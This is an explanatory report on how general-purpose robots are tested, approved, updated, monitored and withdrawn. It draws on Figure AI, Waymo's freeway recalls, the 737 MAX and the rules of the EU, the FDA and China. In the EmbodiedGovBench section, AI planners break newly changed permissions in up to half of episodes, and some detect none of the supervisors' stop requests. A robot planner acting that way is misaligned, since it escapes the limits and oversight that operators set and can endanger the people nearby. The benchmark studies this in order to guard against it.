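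Figure AI learned from its Figure 02 pilot that the forearm broke down more often than any other part. The forearm had to fit wiring, a circuit board and three directions of movement into a small, hot space. For the next model, Figure 03, engineers removed the board and the moving cables and connected each wrist motor directly to the main computer. Because the design changed, Figure 02's record can't be assumed to apply to Figure 03. Figure has retired Figure 02, and in September 2026 it had most of those robots melted down to protect their design.

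Figure has provided more open evidence about its Figure 03 robots. In May 2026 it livestreamed a group of them sorting packages for almost a week, and in a ten-hour contest one of them performed 98.5 percent as well as a human. Viewers could see fumbles that an editor would cut from a video, but the test covered only speed and endurance.

### The engineer's lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* summarises the complaint, which mostly concerns the Figure 02 robot and the employees who worked near it.

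Gruendel says that when he arrived, Figure had no formal safety procedures, system for reporting incidents or process for assessing the robots' risks. Executives approved his first safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. Early in 2025, chief executive Brett Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel wrote a plan, and he says Adcock skipped the meeting about it and ignored a shorter version. He also claims that the company weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors, and that he warned this "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

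In July 2025 Gruendel measured how hard the robot could hit. By his account, the force was twenty times the threshold of pain and more than twice what would fracture an adult's skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. He pressed for an emergency stop to protect staff, and says Figure began the work and then largely abandoned it. The company dismissed him in September.

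Figure says it fired Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims are "falsehoods" it will discredit in court. Gruendel says he received a $10,000 raise and a note praising his work the day after the impact test, which, if true, would weaken Figure's stated reason for firing him. The suit was still pending in March 2026, according to AllMind's news summary *Meet Figure AI*.

Nobody has tested these allegations at trial, and a verdict may depend on why Figure dismissed Gruendel and not settle whether its robots were safe. An impact test also measures what a robot can do at its worst, though engineers may limit its speed in normal use. But the dispute shows how little an outsider can check. Because Figure hasn't published a record of near misses and the safety requirements for each stage, customers can't compare them with Gruendel's account and have to choose whom to believe.

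### Speed and force near people

Small robot arms have worked next to people in factories for years, mainly because engineers limit how hard the arms can hit. The international technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, gives limits for each part of the body, based largely on when contact starts to hurt. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons for a steady push and 280 newtons for a brief impact.

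To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the struck body part as a spring. The energy of the collision compresses the spring, so

½ μv² = F² / 2k

and the highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(μk)

where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part and μ combines the masses of the person and the robot as μ = 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂). For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kg. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 20 kg, μ is 13.3 kg and

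v = 280 / √(13.3 × 25,000) ≈ 0.49 metres per second

This speed is less than half of walking speed, which is one reason companies prefer fences for heavy or fast work. In this model, force rises in proportion to speed. If Gruendel's measurement is right, the robot would have to move at about a twentieth of the speed in his test to bring the force down to the pain threshold.

Limiting the speed of a humanoid's arms does much less to protect people if the robot falls. If a 60 kg robot loses its balance and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, gravity gives it about 470 joules, however slowly it was moving beforehand. The Berlin delivery robot, which weighs more than twice as much, has about 10 joules of kinetic energy at its top speed. Force limits are also designed for blunt contact, so they offer little protection if the robot is holding scissors.

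As a result, humanoids have spent little time in workplaces they share with people. In October 2026, Koetsier expected them to leave their safety cages within 18 months, with companies such as Agility, Boston Dynamics and 1X already taking large orders. He also thought the standards for robots that work without fences were nowhere near ready.

### Remote operators in the home

In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a home humanoid priced at $20,000 or $499 a month. NEO weighs about 30 kg and has a soft covering. Its motors move its joints by pulling on cords, so its limbs yield more easily than a factory robot's. 1X also planned to keep NEO from handling hot, heavy or sharp objects.

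For chores NEO has not learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot remotely and sees through its cameras. According to the company, the owner must approve each session, and can mark rooms as off limits and have people blurred in the video. The recordings then help train the robot to do the chore by itself.

This arrangement is partly a safety measure, because a person will usually recognise a toddler under a table or a pan of hot oil. But the operator isn't equivalent to a safety driver, because they watch the robot only during booked sessions and control it through a delayed connection. If the picture and the command take a total of 0.2 seconds to travel, an arm moving at 1 metre per second covers 20 centimetres before a correction arrives, even if the operator reacts instantly. And if the robot pins its owner, there is no passer-by to press the stop button.

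Remote operation also makes the evidence harder to interpret. A robot that folded laundry without incident for 100 hours may have had a person in control for 90 of them. Companies should report remote-controlled and autonomous hours separately, because moving from mostly one to mostly the other is a new stage, even if the robot stays in the same kitchen. At launch, 1X published videos and specifications for NEO but no rates of falls, injuries or failed tasks.

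Figure also plans to enter the home. Adcock said in May 2026 that the company would soon lease Figure 03 to households for about $600 a month. In a factory, the employer can train everyone who comes near the robot and keep the floor clear. A home has children, pets, clutter and changing light, as Erikk Cass of iMerit told Koetsier. Cass thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless car companies in collecting and learning from failures. His description of a home is hard to dispute, but his firm has an interest in the conclusion about humanoid makers because it sells data services.

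### How AI labs release robot models

Some developers supply the model and leave the body to other companies, so they control access to the software. Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a vision-language-action model, in March 2025 and gave it only to partners and a small group of "trusted testers", which included Agility and Boston Dynamics. That June it offered the testers a version that runs on the robot's own computer. In September 2025 it opened Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a related model that reasons about a scene and plans the steps, to developers generally, but limited the new version of Gemini Robotics, which directly produces movements, to selected partners. This order makes sense because the planning model needs other software to move anything.

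The lab also published a set of safety questions called ASIMOV, partly based on injury reports from American hospitals. It tests whether a model recognises dangerous or unwelcome actions, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove. In the original study, models given the best set of written rules of conduct agreed with human judgments 84.3 percent of the time.

These questions address what Kim and colleagues call decision safety. But a model can answer correctly about a stove and still move the toy there, because answering a question and controlling an arm are different tasks. A score of 84.3 percent also means roughly one disagreement in every six or seven questions, and Google DeepMind has not published a minimum score for release. The lab expects robot makers to add their own controls on force, collisions and balance, and recommends that developers test the complete robot.

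Limited access gives a lab some of the benefits of an early trial phase, since the lab can learn from a few competent users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. But limiting access is voluntary. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, released the weights of its π0 model in February 2025, and Nvidia did the same with a model for humanoids a month later. Anyone can run such a model on a cheap robot arm, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

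### What law and standards require

Most robot rules describe how to build a safe machine but do not set stages it must pass through. One such rule is ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, which was revised in 2025. Its first part is for robot manufacturers, and its second is for installers and covers the whole cell, including fences, sensors, tools and the limits for contact with people. The installer assesses the hazards, adds protection and documents the result. ISO itself does not approve robots or installations.

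ISO 13482, from 2014, does the same for personal care robots, such as machines that fetch things or help people walk. A new edition was in the final stage of approval in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a guide from the French publication Robot Magazine.

Neither standard fully covers a robot that must keep moving to stay upright. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", including two-legged ones, but it had no publication date as of September 2026. A hospital or factory that buys a walking robot today therefore has no finished standard that explains what a safe stop is for it.

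The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It is binding, but manufacturers of most machines can declare compliance themselves. They assess the risks, compile a technical file, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. An outside certifier, called a notified body, must examine machines on a short list, including those in which a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function.

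This exception is narrower than it may seem. Suppose a vision-language-action model decides where a robot's arm goes, while a conventional controller limits the force and stops the arm when someone comes close. The manufacturer can argue that the controller performs the safety functions, and so certify its own robot. That gives engineers a good reason to keep basic protection out of the model, but no outsider then has to check whether the model makes sensible decisions, such as whether to hand someone a knife. Manufacturers may also dispute whether a model that stops learning before sale is "self-evolving".

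Le Fil Robotique notes that the standards for a humanoid can depend on whether it works on a production line or as a service robot, so a buyer has to define its use first. General-purpose robots cause the same difficulty in medical device law, where a product's class depends on its intended use.

The EU's AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed its most demanding parts, the rules for "high-risk" systems. According to Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems. For AI in products, the Act generally relies on the check that product law already requires. A company selling a robot in Europe in 2027 will therefore have to satisfy machinery law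 well before the high-risk rules for products apply.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan from China's industry ministry that was open for comment from 25 August to 23 September. The draft calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading a robot's capabilities, rules for safety and ethics, and a unique identifier for each robot. A regulator or buyer could use the capability grades as part of a gate by refusing robots below a certain grade, but the draft is only a plan for writing standards.

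The Chinese government has a faster timetable for deployment. In June 2026 it launched a programme that aims for regular deployment in representative settings by the end of the year and the capacity to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000. Xinhua reports that reflections and dust still interfere with the robots' perception in factories. If both timetables hold, thousands of robots could be at work before the standards for judging them are finished.

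| Instrument | Status | Function |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | Revised in 2025 | Design rule |
| ISO 13482, personal care robots | 2014 edition, with a new one in final approval in September 2026 | Design rule |
| ISO 25785-1, robots that must balance | Unpublished in September 2026 | Future design rule |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Self-declaration for most machines, a gate for some learned safety functions |
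| EU AI Act | High-risk rules from December 2027 and August 2028 | Mostly self-declaration, a gate where product law requires an outside check |
| China's draft | Comment period ended 23 September 2026 | Plan for design rules and test methods |

Even when an outside certifier checks the machine, it does so only once, before sale. None of these instruments requires a company to start with a few robots and report the results before adding more. Liu finds that none of them provides regular public information about deployments either. Liu mainly worries that governments will be too slow to notice and respond to the effects of such robots, especially on work and markets. Safety regulators also need to know how many robots are working, where, and on what tasks.

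Research has done little to fill the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with less work on standards, cybersecurity and social effects. *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* (Hsu, 2026) argues that existing frameworks are designed for predictable machines in controlled settings.

### Are care robots ready?

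Companies often name care as a future market for general-purpose robots. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027), a review that appeared in November 2026 ahead of its formal publication, offers a way to test claims that such robots are ready. The review rates 93 AI systems for monitoring or supporting people in care, mainly at home, on two scales. The first measures how far a system acts by itself, from passively collecting data to carrying out care without immediate human confirmation. The second measures its maturity, from a concept to sustained real-world use.

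Sixteen of the 93 systems had a robotic body, and none of the sixteen had reached sustained use. Only four of the other 77 had, and all four analysed data or raised alerts while people decided what to do. Nine of the sixteen robots (56 percent) could at least prepare or trigger an action, compared with 13 of the 77 systems without a body (17 percent).

If chance alone had determined which four of the 93 systems reached sustained use, there would still be a 46 percent probability that none of them was a robot. So the review doesn't show that a robotic body makes a system less likely to reach sustained use, and Ragusa and colleagues call the pattern descriptive. They also searched only journal articles and conference papers, left out warehouse and surgical robots, and counted robots only if they belonged to a wider monitoring or care system. The review could therefore miss a robot that a company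 already has working in a nursing home.

The review contradicts the claim that published research already supports letting robots act independently in care. Only three of the robots could act to some degree and had been tested with real users. One presented patient data to doctors on their rounds, one let a remote visitor move around a home, and one was a small humanoid that helped children manage diabetes. People kept the final authority in all three, and none of the robots lifted a patient.

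ElliQ, a talking companion for older adults, has reached customers through commercial and public programmes. It starts conversations and gives reminders, but its maker does not intend it to diagnose, treat or monitor a decline in health. Some users may find its unprompted remarks intrusive, which is a much smaller harm than a fall. Ragusa and colleagues treat it as a boundary case. Its success suggests that a robot with little power to hurt anyone can reach homes fairly quickly, but it gives little support for releasing a robot with arms.

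### Learning through use

Robot makers have a good argument for getting their machines out of the laboratory early. Engineers could have tested the Figure 02 forearm on a bench for months without reproducing the heat and repetition of daily shifts. A model trained on recordings from one building also needs examples from others, and committees can't write complete standards well without experience of real robots. Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, accordingly wants the US to rely on voluntary, industry-led standards and safety frameworks rather than binding regulation. Agility would benefit from such a policy, but the engineering argument doesn't depend on the company's motives.

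This reasoning is strongest for frequent, minor faults. When a wrist cable breaks, the line stops, someone replaces the cable, and the company improves the design. The reasoning is weaker for serious injuries, because the company may learn of a hazard only after someone has lost an eye. It also depends on the company noticing warnings. If Gruendel is right that Figure had no system for tracking near misses, its engineers could have learned a lot about forearm faults but very little about how close the robot came to hitting people.

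Critics are also right that most of the evidence is private. Customers may see more than the public does, and a large carmaker can demand test data and send its own safety engineers, but a family leasing a humanoid cannot. Agility's stock market listing in November 2026 obliges it to tell investors about risks that could affect the business, but people living near a robot want to know how often accidents happen, not just whether they will hurt the share price.

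Figure AI had clear thresholds for its robots at BMW, down to the second, but they covered production. There is still no public threshold for harm that would keep a robot in its cell, and no one outside the company has the power to enforce one. Companies can also learn from deployments without keeping the results secret. Figure says that "every intervention logged" shaped its next robot. It could publish the number of interventions in each shift without revealing how the robot works, and readers could then see whether the robot had ever met its target of zero.

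## Updates, monitoring and withdrawal after approval

An approval covers one version of a robot in one setting, and both soon change. The developer retrains the model, someone fits a different gripper, and a hospital buys new beds. After watching a robot fetch gloves for six months, nurses will probably ask it to do things they wouldn't have asked of it in its first week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that MIT automated-vehicle researcher Bryan Reimer has a similar worry about the miles Waymo drove with older cars and software.

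Most update rules try to sort changes by how much they could affect safety. If every change needed a new approval, the fix for a dangerous fault might wait months while the regulator reviewed minor changes, such as a new voice. But without any further approvals, a hospital robot may soon have little in common with the one the regulator approved.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get future updates authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency authorises the changes as part of the original marketing application, so the manufacturer doesn't have to file a new application for each one (law firm Ropes & Gray, 2024). The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends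 that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects.

The manufacturer of a robot that steadies patients as they stand up might plan to retrain its fall-detection software on recordings from more hospitals. The test protocol could require the new version to detect the start of at least 297 of 300 staged falls that the developers had never seen, and include steps for restoring the old version. The impact assessment would cover side effects, such as a more sensitive detector causing the robot to grab patients who are only sitting down. If the new version failed the test, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. Even a pass with three misses would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 2.6 percent, so the test protocol deserves as much scrutiny as the original evidence.

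A change control plan has to keep the device within its intended use. A 2019 discussion paper from the FDA gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer could reduce false alarms under an agreed plan, but would need a new review to claim that the software predicts instability 15 minutes ahead. The current guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

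Unlike ordinary 510(k) clearance, these plans hold every version to a fixed pass mark, which prevents the slow drift that comes from comparing each version only with its predecessor. They suit a fall detector well because it performs a single task. Retraining a vision-language-action model to open drawers better may also change how the robot passes people in a corridor, and a protocol that tests only drawer opening would not detect that change. A plan for such a robot should therefore require tests of tasks the developer did not mean to change.

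Retesting many tasks makes chance failures more common. If a developer retests 40 tasks on which performance has not changed, and allows a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each, about two will appear to have got worse by chance, and there is an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The developer will be tempted to rerun the failed tests until they pass. The plan should therefore state beforehand how many repeat trials a failed task gets, and count the original failures along with the new results.

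### Permit modifications in California

California requires vehicle companies to get a permit modification before making any of seven listed changes. According to Covington, these range from a new level of automation to different days of operation. A modification brings further requirements for mileage, the safety case and documents. The trucking objection from SVLG, the Silicon Valley business group, was to this rule, which can apply when a company adds just a few local roads.

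Changes of this kind are fairly easy to check from outside, because anyone can see a truck on a road where it has no permission to drive. Outsiders cannot see a new software release, which can change the behaviour of every car in the fleet overnight. The FDA's plans instead hold the intended use steady and control how the software may change. A general-purpose robot needs both controls because its model and its tasks can change independently. For example, a hospital may give the same model new tasks.

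### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how an update can go beyond what the assessment supporting it covered. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the original 737's 1967 certificate, so Boeing could concentrate on what was new. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in certain steep manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with flight-control software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

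MCAS originally acted only at high speed, when the aircraft met the air at a steep angle and was under a strong g-force. It could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed the g-force condition, so one faulty angle sensor could set MCAS off. If the pilots corrected the movement, the software could repeat it.

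Boeing did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training did not. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to a unit of Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the unit's respondents perceived undue pressure, according to the House transportation committee's final report on the MAX (2020).

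The House report also covers the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct a false activation within about four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. Most airline pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave it out of their manual.

The night before the Lion Air crash, a replacement sensor on the aircraft read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the motor that moves the tail. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written report omitted this step and the continuous stall warning. Mechanics treated the fault as routine, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

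After that crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, but the Ethiopian crash happened before the fix was ready. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. The corrected MCAS compares readings from two sensors, acts only once per event and can't overpower the pilots.

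A regulator will never have enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so some delegation is unavoidable, although critics often blame it. Approving a modified machine by examining the modifications is also reasonable. But Boeing had assessed a weak function that acted only when two conditions were met, and then fitted a stronger one with the same name and fewer conditions. No rule required anyone to reassess how the whole function would behave with a broken sensor and two surprised pilots.

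### What a robot update rule has to catch

A developer might raise a robot's pulling force from 20 to 80 newtons so that it can open stiff drawers. The developer would list this in the release notes as "improved drawer opening", but the robot could now do much more damage if it catches an infusion line. Any increase in force, speed, reach or access should therefore go back to the approver, even if the developer considers it minor.

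The same should apply when an update removes a check. An arm that moves only when a camera and a touch sensor agree is a different machine once the camera alone can start it, even if its average success rate rises. Such checks cause needless stops, so developers like to remove them. Uber delayed its test car's emergency braking for a similar reason, to avoid false alarms.

Human reactions need separate tests. If the safety case assumes that a nurse will press the stop button within two seconds, testers should introduce an unexpected fault while ordinary nurses are in the middle of a busy task and time their responses. The hospital also needs to know what each update changes, because nurses can't respond sensibly to a function nobody has told them about.

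Small changes can add up across updates, as they do along a chain of predicates, even if each one is below the threshold for reporting. The approver should therefore compare every release with the last version it assessed in full.

Developers may fairly complain that such a rule slows repairs. An update that only restricts the robot, for example by lowering its speed or blocking a task, could go out immediately and be tested afterward. Even these updates need some care, because a robot that stops more often may block more doorways. Other updates could go to a few robots first and to the rest after an agreed number of hours without incident, which limits how many people a shared fault can affect.

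### Testing whether a robot survives an upgrade

Few researchers have tested what happens when part of a robot's software changes while it is working. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) did so in *EmbodiedGovBench*, using simulated kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. In 25 episodes, they upgraded one of the robot's abilities mid-task. The upgrade might give the ability a new version number, change what the robot was allowed to do, or retire the ability. The robot was supposed to notice the change, check its plan against the new permissions, and continue or refuse.

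The study compared four planning systems. The first chose actions based on how feasible they looked, the second considered only task completion, and the third wrote code to combine actions. The fourth was the second planner with added checks on permissions and versions.

| System | Upgrades noticed | Broke new permissions | Adaptation score (0 to 1) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility-based | 68% | 28% | 0 | 100% |
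| Task-only | 40% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Code-writing | 40% | 47% | 0 | 100% |
| Task-only with checks | 100% | 0% | 0.32 | 80% |

A buyer who looked only at completed tasks would choose any of the first three systems over the last. This is the most useful result in the study, because robot companies mostly publish completion rates. The system with checks did finish fewer tasks and was poor at finding a permitted way to continue, so a hospital that installed it would have to plan for more refusals.

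The zero violations are weaker evidence than they seem, because Qin and colleagues both built the checks and wrote the rules that defined a violation. Also, 25 clean episodes can rule out only violation rates above about 11 percent. The feasibility-based and code-writing systems were simplified imitations of published designs. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that a high score predicts fewer problems in real use.

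The benchmark also labelled its upgrades. A version checker can detect that "pick up" has gone from version 1 to version 2, or that the robot may no longer pick up knives, but not that a retrained model with the same permissions now swings the robot's elbow wider. Detecting this requires physical trials of the old and new versions on the same tasks. The benchmark is therefore a good model for testing whether a robot follows changed rules, but it covers little of what can go wrong when the robot's movements change.

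### What to log, and what to divide it by

When something goes wrong, investigators need to know which version was running and what task the robot was attempting. Qin and colleagues propose that the log record who requested an action, who carried it out, which permission check applied, whether a person intervened, and whether an upgrade or a degraded sensor contributed. A robot should also store its camera images, joint forces and commands from before and after the event.

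Incident counts mean little without exposure figures. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, from the insurers' study of about 50 million driverless miles. Over that distance, Waymo's rate gives roughly 64 crashes, which would look alarming on its own, but human drivers would have had about 203. Miles are a suitable measure for cars, but for a ward robot the hospital should record hours of movement, tasks of each kind and how often someone came within reach, because a thousand hours in an empty basement carry little risk.

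A hospital can then set an alarm level. Suppose it approved a robot that was expected to brush against someone about once every 1,000 hours, and its robots run for a total of 2,000 hours a month. It expects about two contacts a month. If it halts the robots after six contacts in a month, it has a 1.7 percent chance of a false alarm in any month when the rate hasn't changed. But if an update triples the rate, the hospital has only a 55 percent chance of noticing in the first month and an 80 percent chance of noticing by the end of the second. Halting after four contacts would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms. The hospital should halt the robots after a single serious injury, such as a broken hip.

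All of this depends on people reporting what happens, and medical device surveillance gives little reason to expect that they will. In 1986 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that hospitals reported less than 1 percent of device problems to the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach the agency. Congress has required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries since 1990. But for two decades the FDA let some manufacturers file summary reports outside its public database, so doctors and patients searching the database could not see them. The FDA ended the practice in 2019 and released about 5.7 million of these reports.

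When so few problems are reported, even a trend in the reports can mislead. If the share of problems that staff report rises from 1 to 2 percent, the number of reports doubles even though the device is no more dangerous. A manufacturer that collects reports diligently will also look worse than one that never asks for them.

Robots are easier to monitor in one respect, because they can record hard contacts, emergency stops and falls automatically. But these logs miss harm that the sensors don't register, such as a wrong tablet on a bedside table, and the company usually controls the data, so an approver should compare the logs with the hospital's own accident records. California has created an outside source of information on driverless cars. Since July 2026, police officers there have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless vehicle apparently break a traffic law, and Covington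 reports that the company must respond within 72 hours.

Nurses and robot supervisors who report near misses could be protected much as pilots are. Pilots can send confidential reports to a programme run by NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. The protection shouldn't cover companies that conceal injuries.

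### Waymo and the freeways

In 2026, Waymo and its regulators repeatedly narrowed the operating domain of a fleet already in service. The company had offered freeway rides in California since November 2025, after years of freeway driving.

In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, according to federal recall documents cited by The Washington Times (2026). Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that the committee restricted freeway driving in Phoenix while the company worked on a fix. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

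The committee had acted quickly but restricted only the cars in one city. Its cars elsewhere could make similar mistakes, and they met other construction zones, though the ramps in Phoenix and the cones in California may have looked like separate problems at the time. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety agency, gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Until a company knows which faults are local, it should restrict every machine that runs the affected software.

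Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide and recalled 3,871 vehicles. A software recall usually means an update. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a summary of the federal record, gives 16 June as the start of the corrective release. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides starting in late July.

The fix was not good enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

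On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit to bar its driverless cars from California's freeways. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. State rules would also have allowed the DMV to revoke the permit on that ground. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". It continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

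By the end of November Waymo had filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a problem the company had already fixed with an update. The other was for closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no permanent remedy, so it kept the cars off freeways. In the spring, when its cars had trouble with flooded roads, it had similarly tightened its weather limits and changed its maps as an interim measure, according to NHTSA.

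Waymo's crash record is weak evidence against the ban. The company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but its human benchmark excludes freeways. An average over millions of miles would also hide a specific danger to road workers, who have no car body around them if a vehicle comes through the cones at speed. The ban has a drawback, since some passengers will presumably travel in human-driven cars instead. But the DMV left the rest of the service running, and it acted on near misses, as none of the November incidents hurt anyone. It imposed the ban six days after the Route 101 incident, whereas it had taken three weeks to suspend Cruise after a serious injury.

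Its conditions for lifting the ban are less satisfactory. Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports no timetable, and the public statements give no maximum acceptable failure rate. There were 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These figures can't show whether the June update helped, because they don't include how many closures the cars passed. If the cars passed twice as many in the autumn, the rate per closure fell by more than half, but if they passed half as many, it rose by about 70 percent.

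The DMV should ask how many closures the cars meet, as well as how many freeway miles they drive, and could then set a standard. A test with 300 staged closures and no errors would rule out only failure rates above 1 percent. At that rate, a fleet that met 1,000 closures a week could still enter ten of them, so some of the evidence will have to come from supervised driving on real freeways.

### A withdrawal rule that someone will use

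Waymo could remove freeways from its service within days because, according to its recall report, it owns all the affected vehicles. A company that has sold robots to hundreds of households may find that some are offline and that some owners decline the update. Before the first sale, an approver should require proof that the company can restrict every robot remotely, and that a robot which loses contact for too long restricts its own operation. The robot must also obey supervisors' requests to stop or change course in the middle of a task. In EmbodiedGovBench, the feasibility-based and task-only planners detected none of these requests.

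Money is a bigger obstacle. A company that leases 1,000 robots at $600 a month loses $1.2 million in a two-month halt. If its managers think a fault has a 10 percent chance of causing a $3 million injury claim, carrying on has an expected cost of $300,000 and looks $900,000 cheaper than halting. If the regulator had an even chance of finding out, the fine for ignoring the stopping rule would have to exceed $1.8 million to make halting cheaper. Many managers would stop anyway to protect people or the company's name. But Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, which gave it a strong reason to describe changes as small.

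Customers may also resist a withdrawal. A hospital that has cut its portering staff can't easily stop using the robots, and patients could suffer if supplies stopped arriving. Hospitals should keep enough staff and trolleys to manage without robots, and practise doing so a few times a year. Allowing partial withdrawal also makes a rule more credible, because it disrupts the hospital less. A supervisor who can lock the arms and leave the carts running will act on weaker evidence than one who can only switch everything off.

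The stopping rule should specify both the trigger and the evidence needed to lift the limits it imposes. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the fleet should count the events and have the authority to impose the limits. If the company had to deposit money in advance to compensate customers for a halt, it would have a weaker argument that it can't afford to stop. It would still lose sales, so it should not decide when the robots return. After grounding the 737 MAX, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft and inspected each one itself. It began returning some of that work to Boeing only in 2025.

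## Proposed gates for general-purpose robots and a worked example

During 2026, several research groups published plans for gates that a general-purpose robot would pass through between the laboratory and work with little supervision. The plans borrow from older systems for technologies, medical devices, drugs and cars, and they agree on much. But they give much less detail about how many injuries a robot can cause and still pass.

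### From an empty operating room to a nurse's job

Kernbach, Brat and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots in the operating room*, propose a route by which humanoids could start work around surgery:

- Laboratory: the robot learns to recognise, grasp and hand over objects. Testers mark each skill as pass or fail, or count how many objects end up in the right place.
- Varied settings: it practises in simulators and in easier real places, such as homes, to show that its skills carry over.
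- Rehearsal: it works in a realistic operating room with no patient.
- Stage 1: it cleans and prepares the room between operations.
- Stage 2: it takes on parts of two nursing jobs. A circulating nurse fetches supplies and adjusts equipment, while a scrub nurse keeps the instruments sterile and passes them to the surgeon.

Surgery itself stays out of scope.

In the rehearsal, testers score whether the robot understood an instruction separately from whether it carried it out. Other developers should do the same, because a robot that smoothly hands over the wrong clamp needs a different repair from one that drops the right clamp, and a single success rate doesn't distinguish the two failures.

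Kernbach and colleagues would let a robot advance only after it meets "predefined safety thresholds", but they don't propose any values. The performance figures they cite fall far short of what a scrub nurse needs. In one case, success at placing objects rose from 32 to 71 percent, but the robot still failed more than a quarter of the time. They also class cleaning as low-risk, while acknowledging that a small lapse in sterility can do a patient disproportionate harm. A robot's log won't show a patch of table it missed, so someone would have to swab the surfaces to check.

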